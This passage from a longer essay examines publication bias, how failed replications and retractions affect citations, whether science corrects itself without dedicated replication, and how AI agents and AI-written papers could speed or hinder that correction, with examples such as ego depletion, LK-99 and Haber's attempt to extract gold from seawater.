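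The 20 percent figure depends on the tests' power and false positive rate. The break-even point would fall to about 9 percent if the tests had 80 percent power, and it would rise if false positives were more common. If researchers adjust their analyses until a quarter of their tests of false claims come out positive, while readers still assume that only 5 percent do, some false claims will become accepted even if journals publish every negative result.

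Antidepressant trials give an idea of actual publication rates. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of FDA-registered trials, which found that companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published three as negative and five as if they were positive. Three in 24 is above the 9 percent break-even point, but that comparison leaves out the five published as positive, which outnumber the three published as negative.

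The model by Nissen and colleagues may overestimate how often false claims become accepted in fields where a claim's popularity makes negative results surprising and therefore easier to publish. Adding this effect to the model made false claims much less likely to become accepted. Something similar seems to have happened with the hypothesis in evolutionary biology that linked bodily symmetry to mating success. The first papers all reported strong associations, and later ones increasingly found none. Nissen and colleagues also limit their argument to modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies, which excludes claims with far more evidence, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

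The model has only one step when nobody repeats a finding. A single positive paper raises belief in the finding from 50 percent to 12/13, or 92 percent, so a field that accepts claims at 90 percent would immediately treat it as fact.

AI could raise or lower the share of negative results that get published. Evans found that claims of no effect became rarer after ChatGPT's release. If AI contributed to that decline, it has made the underreporting of negative results worse. But AI agents could also write up the failed tests that people now leave unpublished.

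### Citations after a failed replication

Citations give a rough idea of whether researchers stop relying on a finding after it fails to replicate. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) studied 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. They gained about 16 more citations a year, and this difference did not change noticeably after the replications were published. Only 12 percent of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they say their data can't test this.

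Other researchers have found less of a link between citations and replicability. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used data from 190 replication attempts and found that citations were a weak and inconsistent guide to quality. Findings that fail to replicate may therefore not attract extra citations in general. But even with an ordinary number of citations, they can do a lot of harm if researchers keep citing them as true.

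In psychology, estimates of how much a failed replication reduces citations range from almost nothing to a modest amount. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

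*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports the largest fall in citations after a failed replication. The study compared the citations of 228 papers before and after a failed replication, allowing for the usual rise and fall as papers age. Failure was associated with a drop from about 24 citations a year to 21, or 14 percent, and the drop grew over time. Because every paper in the study had failed to replicate, Clark and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as growing distrust of older methods in psychology.

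Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, addressed that problem with a comparison group. They started with 204 economics papers, of which 111 had failed to replicate, and matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers that had nearly the same citations year by year. They found no evidence that a failed replication reduced citations. Ankel-Peters and Fiala, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found the same for critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, even when a comment identified serious problems. Other economists barely cited the comments.

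Citation counts can't show whether the citing authors still believe a finding. To find out, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) read 604 papers that cited one of five original psychology studies, and reported the results in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. Replications of the five studies were 23 to 211 times larger than the originals and found almost no effect.

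One of the original studies, with 67 participants, reported a very large effect for ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. The share of citations of the original that were favourable was 79 percent before the replication and 77 percent after it. In 2019, only 18 percent of the papers that cited the original also cited the replication. Researchers responded somewhat more to a failed replication of a study on whether facial expressions influence emotions. The share of favourable citations fell from 88 to 78 percent, and the share of papers that also cited the replication rose from 13 to 41 percent.

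Researchers may have good reasons to keep believing an original study after a failed replication. The ego depletion replication, for example, used a modified task on a computer. But of 60 papers that cited both an original study and its replication and still favoured the original, only 31 gave a reason. Hardwicke and colleagues chose prominent replications, so researchers may be even less aware of ordinary ones.

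### Why retractions have more effect

Retractions reduce citations much more than failed replications do. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which retracted papers received 65 and 69 percent fewer citations a year than similar papers. Even so, several of the ten most-cited retracted papers have received more citations after retraction than before.

A retraction usually means that a journal considers the conclusions unreliable, whereas a failed replication is easier to dispute. Where the failed replication is published may also affect whether people keep believing the finding. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reported three experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original researchers accepted that they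 had been wrong. Most replications appear in other journals, and researchers often defend their work.

In one of the biomedical studies, papers on related subjects also lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations after a retraction. That drop may be too small for papers that relied on the retracted result and too large for those that only shared its subject.

### Showing replications to readers

If researchers overlook failed replications because they don't know about them, better tools could help. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a UK government-funded project, has built several around the FLoRA database. A browser extension shows known replications and retractions beside search results. FORRT also offers an add-on for the reference manager Zotero that adds tags such as "Replication: Failure" to papers in a user's library.

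The project is also testing whether informing researchers changes their behaviour. *FLoRA-Notify* describes a randomised trial in which preprint authors receive information about replications of studies. In the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* trial, authors who have cited retracted papers receive emails. These trials can separate the effect of a warning from everything else that changes after a failed replication or a retraction, which the citation studies struggle to do. The Good Science Project would go further and have the NIH mark down grant applicants who cite an original study but not its replication.

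FORRT's team is also repeating the citation studies on a larger scale. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) draws on more than 1,000 replications from different fields and compares papers that failed to replicate with matched controls. The team presented preliminary results in May 2026, but the abstract gives no estimate of the effect.

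These tools can report only the replications that someone has recorded. *Did you know this study was replicated?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler) describes a process in which a language model helps to identify replications and their outcomes, and two people then check every entry. About 1,000 pairs of studies were waiting for this check. A larger problem is that the replicability of more than 95 percent of psychological research is unknown, according to *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026). A paper with no warning label is therefore much more likely to be untested than to have been replicated successfully.

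### AI systems as readers

Most of the citations in these studies predate ChatGPT, so the studies measure how people respond to failed replications. They suggest some ways AI systems might do better or worse, but these are only predictions.

An AI agent can read more papers than a person, so it should come across more failed replications. If 3 percent of the papers that cite a finding also cite its failed replication, someone who reads 20 of them at random has a 54 percent chance of seeing no citation of the replication. For an agent that reads 200, the chance is about 0.2 percent. But the agent would also read many papers that treat the finding as true. If it judged the finding by counting the papers on each side, it would side with the original study however large the replication was.

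AI-written papers could also make one result look like several. In the example from Nissen's model, one positive result raises belief from 50 to 92 percent. If two AI-written papers repeat that result without new data, and a reader counts all three papers as separate experiments, the reader's belief rises to 99.9 percent. Human authors cause the same error when they repeat one another's claims, but AI systems could do it much faster.

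Corrections may not reach a model that answers from memory. If the model learned a claim from its training data before a replication failed, a later notice on the journal's website will not change its answers unless it looks up the paper or its developers retrain it. Corrections to an unchecked AI-generated finding face the same problem once the finding enters the training data of later models.

An agent that looks things up could check every reference automatically, because FLoRA's software can return a paper's known replications from its standard identifier. That would take less effort than persuading thousands of scientists to install an add-on. For the many findings with no replication on record, the agent would still have to estimate how likely each one is to be true and count how many its argument depends on. If the premises were independent and each 90 percent likely to be true, the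 chance that all of them were true would fall below half once there were seven. An agent could build an argument on seven premises in an afternoon, while a laboratory would need 25 days to test one of them in a single batch of liver organoids.

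## Whether science corrects itself without dedicated replication

Some scientists expect ordinary research to remove false findings even if nobody sets out to replicate them. If the drug vorinostat does not reduce scarring, projects that assume it does will fail, and researchers will eventually drop the idea.

### The self-corrective thesis

Around 1900 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that science deserves trust because its method corrects its own mistakes if people apply it for long enough. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a related argument in 1938. Both arguments work best for proportions. Someone can estimate what share of the beans in a bag are white by drawing a handful. The first handful may be misleading, but further random draws will bring the estimate as close to the truth as anyone likes. The argument puts no limit on how long this takes, so it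 is compatible with an error that lasts a century.

Romero's *Philosophy of Science and The Replicability Crisis* states the general version of the thesis, which is that science, given enough time, will reject false theories and move towards more accurate ones. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this combines two claims, that science will detect its errors and that it will replace them with something better. With the beans, the draws that discredit the old estimate also supply the new one, but evidence against a theory doesn't usually supply a better theory. If a trial of vorinostat failed, doctors would have a reason to doubt the organoid result, but they would not know which drug to try next. Laudan concluded that Peirce had defended the thesis only for the easy case.

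Deborah Mayo, another philosopher, defends Peirce by interpreting the thesis more modestly, so that a method corrects itself if it can detect and control its own errors. On that reading, Laudan's second claim is unnecessary. AI can now supply replacement theories within hours, but they may be no closer to the truth than the theories they replace.

### Why correction is not automatic

Romero also gives a narrower version of the thesis, which is that if laboratories keep repeating an experiment and someone pools the results in a meta-analysis, the pooled estimate should approach the true effect size. The statistics are sound, but most findings are never repeated. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016), Romero simulated communities of scientists who do repeat experiments and pool the results. Whether their estimates reached the true effect size depended on how the community was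 organised, including its resources, its biases and what it published.

Romero leaves open that science can correct itself, but concludes that it would need some other mechanism to do so. Bruner and Holman, in *Self-Correction in Science*, reply that correction is possible if scientists are committed to seeking the truth and develop new methods of inference. This concedes part of Romero's point, since some communities may lack a shared commitment to the truth.

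Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, estimated what happens to positive findings in psychology:

| Original finding | Correct replication | Wrong replication | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1% or less | Far below 1% | 43% |
| False | 1% or less | 2% | 53% |

By this estimate, replications had corrected at most about one false finding in 56. The split between true and false findings is a rough guess based on the assumption that one tested hypothesis in ten was true. Ioannidis thought that unchallenged false findings could make up 30 to 95 percent of the total, depending on the subfield. The figure of 96 percent of findings without a replication is firmer because it draws on a count of published papers.

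According to Ioannidis, the fact that computers keep improving and planes fly is a common but very weak argument that science must be getting rid of its errors. True findings can multiply while false ones multiply faster. In the earlier example, adding 900 mostly false AI hypotheses nearly doubled a field's real discoveries but increased its false ones more than tenfold.

In *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?* (2022), the psychologists Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe argue that a field should earn credit for self-correction only if outsiders can see it happening. They would look for transparency, such as shared data, and for critical appraisal, such as published criticism. Sharing data doesn't correct errors unless someone examines the data. They think psychology and biomedicine fall far short, especially on criticism.

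### Failed attempts to build on a finding

In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Romero describes how the study inspired a large body of related work. Much of it was *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea with different methods. Researchers could blame a failed conceptual replication on the new method and leave it unpublished, but publish a successful one as further support. Two teams that repeated the original experiment more directly reported in 2011 and 2012, about 15 years after it appeared, that they had failed to reproduce the result.

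A failed follow-up project is also weaker evidence against a finding than a failed replication. Suppose a project that builds on a finding succeeds 30 percent of the time if the finding is true, because new ideas often fail for other reasons, and 5 percent of the time if it is false. Each failure then cuts the odds that the finding is true by about a quarter. A failed replication with 80 percent power cuts them by nearly four fifths. About five failed projects would lower the odds as much as one failed replication, but only if researchers heard about all five.

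A large increase in new findings would slow this process by spreading follow-up work more thinly. Suppose a field has 100 findings and runs 100 follow-up projects a year, spread evenly. A false finding would collect five failures in about five years. With 3,200 findings and 161 projects a year, as in year five of the earlier backlog example, collecting five failures would take about a century. In practice, researchers would concentrate on popular findings, so obscure ones would wait even longer.

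AI could also help science correct itself. If agents shared records of failed projects, one agent might notice that six of these projects, in different countries, had all relied on the same paper.

### Rivals, practical users and pooled results

Rival groups have a reason to look for mistakes that the original team would rather not find. In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer report a survey of about 100 people at a symposium on replication. Of the respondents, 87 percent thought a replication was more informative if a different laboratory did it, and nobody preferred one by the original authors.

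But rival researchers need different methods as well as different loyalties to catch each other's errors. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and for three decades other researchers counted 48 too. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better technique for spreading the chromosomes apart and counted 46. Laboratories that use the same few AI models may likewise share mistakes. However, a sceptic can now have an AI agent look for flaws in a competitor's paper for very little money.

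Practical users can be even less forgiving of errors than rivals. Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* describes how the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia, the basis of fertiliser, using nitrogen from the air. He offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. Carl Bosch, a junior chemist there, got only a few drops before the reaction stopped. He eventually discovered that the nitrogen in the ammonia came from iron nitride, an impurity in some of the iron Ostwald used as a catalyst. Ostwald complained that BASF had given the job to a "know-nothing chemist", but he could not make the process work either and withdrew his patent application.

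BASF wanted to sell ammonia, so it could not overlook the error out of respect for a famous man. The test was also clear, because a chemist can specify the temperature, pressure and catalyst. When an education programme fails, by contrast, its supporters can blame the teachers, the pupils or the town. One reader of von Hippel's essay objected that medicine is also a natural science and has been notoriously slow to correct itself. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, so a useless treatment can look successful for a long time.

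More AI findings would not weaken this test for a product someone is trying to sell, and laboratory robots could speed it up. However, most findings never become products. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, so a second company may repeat a mistake that the first discovered years earlier.

Meta-analysis can reveal an error that no single study could, provided that journals have not filtered the results. Suppose many laboratories test a useless drug with 64 organoids per group, and journals print only the significant reductions in scarring. The average published reduction will be about 8 points, close to the true 10-point effect of the drug described earlier. More studies selected this way would narrow the margin of error but leave the average near 8 points. AI agents could update such averages daily and flag contradictions between papers as soon as they appear, but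 they would need the unpublished results to remove this bias.

### Criticism after publication, and how long it takes

Critics who spot an error in a published paper usually need the data to prove it and an editor willing to act. *When Scientists Don't Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow*, in Scientific American, recounts how its writers asked a diabetes journal for the data behind a study they believed contained fatal statistical errors. The editor in chief refused and told them it was time to stop "this never-ending story". Researchers can also correct their own published work, but Rohrer's *A self-correcting fallacy* reports that psychologists rarely do, partly because they expect it to damage their reputation.

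AI should make errors much easier to find, since an agent can search thousands of papers for impossible numbers. But it also lets people send editors many more complaints, including mistaken ones. Software maintainers already face a similar problem with AI-generated reports of security flaws.

Retractions provide the best measurements of how long formal correction takes. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) examined 15,461 retracted papers published from 2012 to 2021 and found an average of 918 days, or about two and a half years, between publication and retraction. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found median times of 41 days at the engineering society IEEE, 558 at Elsevier, 940 at Wiley and 1,568 at PLoS.

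A publisher with a short delay between publication and retraction may catch most errors early, or it may seldom recheck older papers. IEEE made 99.2 percent of its retractions within a year of publication, which is consistent with either explanation. Average delays also leave out false findings that nobody has retracted, so the true time to correction must be longer. Many retractions involve misconduct or faulty peer review, and these are weak evidence of how long an honest false positive survives.

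A retraction then has to reach the people who use the paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) followed 762 problematic citations of retracted papers and found that the median time to correct one was 1,344 days (3.7 years). The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. These delays depend on Wikipedia's volunteers as well as on scientists, but they still matter for AI because a model may learn a retracted claim from an uncorrected page.

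### A model that keeps score

McElreath and Smaldino model how a field could separate true claims from false ones by tallying each claim's published positive results minus its published negative results. Suppose one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, tests have 80 percent power, and 5 percent of false hypotheses test positive. After one positive result, a hypothesis has about a 2 percent chance of being true. A second positive result raises this to about 20 percent, and a third to about 80 percent. If one new hypothesis in ten were true, two positive results would raise the chance to 97 percent.

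In this model, follow-up work can do the same job as a dedicated replication if it tests the same hypothesis and the result becomes public. The amount of replication mainly affects how many hypotheses reach a high tally, and has little effect on how far people can trust a given tally. If AI flooded a field with claims, most would stay at a tally of one, but a hypothesis that had passed three tests would be about as trustworthy as before, provided the base rate and the quality of the tests held up.

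In the model, negative results for new hypotheses are much less useful than failed replications of published claims. In the example, 1,000 new hypotheses produce about 51 positive results and 949 negative ones. If journals publish all of them and researchers choose what to repeat at random, they will spend most of their effort on hypotheses that have already failed. Leaving out those 949 results does little harm and can even help. Failed replications of published claims are very useful because they reduce confidence in false claims. McElreath and Smaldino find that publishing a failed replication usually adds more information than publishing a successful one, even when the replication has less power than the original study.

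This would be a reason to have AI agents report failed follow-ups before they report every failed first guess. But McElreath and Smaldino caution that their model probably exaggerates the case for not reporting failed first guesses, because it ignores the effort laboratories waste by unknowingly repeating one another's unpublished tests. The model also leaves out researchers' biases.

### Replicating only what attracts interest

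Lewandowsky and Oberauer use simulations to argue for leaving most findings unreplicated. They simulate 100 experiments in a field where 9 percent of hypotheses are true, which gives about 12 significant results. In one version, researchers replicate every significant result before publishing it, which takes about 12 more experiments. In the other, they publish straight away, and the community repeats only the results that interest it, typically one or two. Both versions identify the same number of true and interesting effects, but the second needs about ten fewer experiments. When a good theory guides the research, more of the first results are significant, and replicating them all can increase the number of experiments by nearly 40 percent.

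Between four and five of the 12 published results are false, and the saving means that about four of those are never replicated. Lewandowsky and Oberauer therefore set three conditions. Interest must vary between findings so that the community can choose which to replicate, failed replications must become public, and everyone must treat an unreplicated finding as provisional. They suggest banning citations and press coverage for up to a year, withdrawing the paper if a replication fails, and making the replicators co-authors if it succeeds.

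Few journals work this way, and AI makes the last condition harder to meet. *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* points out that experienced researchers learn to avoid results they distrust, whereas machine-learning studies that pool data from many papers tend to weight every data point equally. A false result that interests nobody could influence a model's predictions for years without anyone choosing to rely on it.

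The argument also assumes that experiments take more time than peer review. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimate that reviewing and editing the 12 papers takes at most 188 hours, or under 20 hours for each replication avoided. This saves time if a replication takes months, but not if an agent can repeat a computer experiment with fresh data in an afternoon. Authors might then as well replicate before they publish.

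### Why nobody checks for free

Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia (2015), in *Above a Swamp*, treat checking as a choice that costs time and money. They count ordinary research that closely builds on a finding as a form of checking, so their argument applies even where nobody runs formal replications. In their model, an author decides whether to work carefully, and a colleague decides whether to check the result. Careful work is always sound, careless work is sometimes sound, and a check always reveals which it is. The colleague gains only by exposing a poor paper. As long as some checking goes on,

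share of poor papers = cost of a check / reward for exposing a poor paper

Suppose a check costs $10,000 and exposing a poor paper is worth $50,000 in publications and reputation to the colleague who does it. Then 20 percent of papers will be poor. If the share were lower, checks would not pay, so colleagues would stop making them and authors would become careless again. Suppose also that half of all careless papers are poor. If a check cost more than $25,000, nobody would check anything and every author would be careless. Half of all papers would then be poor, but the field would look healthier than before because no errors would come to light.

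If AI cut the cost of a check to $5,000, the share of poor papers would fall from 20 to 10 percent. But exposing one poor paper among thousands that hardly anyone reads may bring little credit. If the reward for exposing a poor paper also fell, to $25,000, the share would return to 20 percent.

In the model, the popular remedy of making publications less valuable to authors does not change the share of poor papers, though colleagues catch more of them. Adding potential checkers can backfire if they must share the credit, because each then has less reason to check. Rewarding colleagues for confirming sound papers, as well as for catching poor ones, helps most. When that reward makes up for the effort of checking, a field with no poor papers is possible in the model, but the field is then in effect rewarding replication.

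### LK-99 and the gold in the sea

On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers claiming that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and all known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The team reported that the material's resistance dropped sharply at about 104°C and released a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

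Anyone with a furnace and some common chemicals could try the recipe in a few days, and laboratories around the world did. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised 104°C as the temperature at which copper sulfide, a likely impurity, changes its structure. Researchers in Beijing measured copper sulfide and found a similar drop in resistance. A group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 without the impurity and found that they were insulators. By the middle of August, less than four weeks after the announcement, most specialists considered the question settled, although some of the original researchers continued to defend the claim.

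Cold fusion followed a similar course in 1989, when two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory apparatus. Within six months, von Hippel writes, other scientists had pointed out inconsistencies and several laboratories had reported failing to replicate the result.

An 1878 article suggested that sea water contains about 65 micrograms of gold per litre. After the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber hoped to pay Germany's war reparations with this gold. His laboratory spent years developing ways to extract it, one of which would have been profitable if the figure had been right. In 1923, 45 years after the article, Haber took measurements at sea in a laboratory his backers had built on an ocean liner. He found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected.

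Haber was as capable as the people who tested LK-99, and he had a strong financial reason to get the concentration of gold in seawater right. But his early work did not depend on that figure, because a method for extracting gold can work in a laboratory however little gold the sea contains. The Beijing and Stuttgart groups tested the disputed LK-99 claim itself and posted their results within weeks.

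Much of the field also paid attention to LK-99. Laboratories put other work aside because a room-temperature superconductor would have transformed electronics and power grids. They could do that for a few spectacular claims a year, but hardly for each of the roughly 380,000 promising crystals on GNoME's list.
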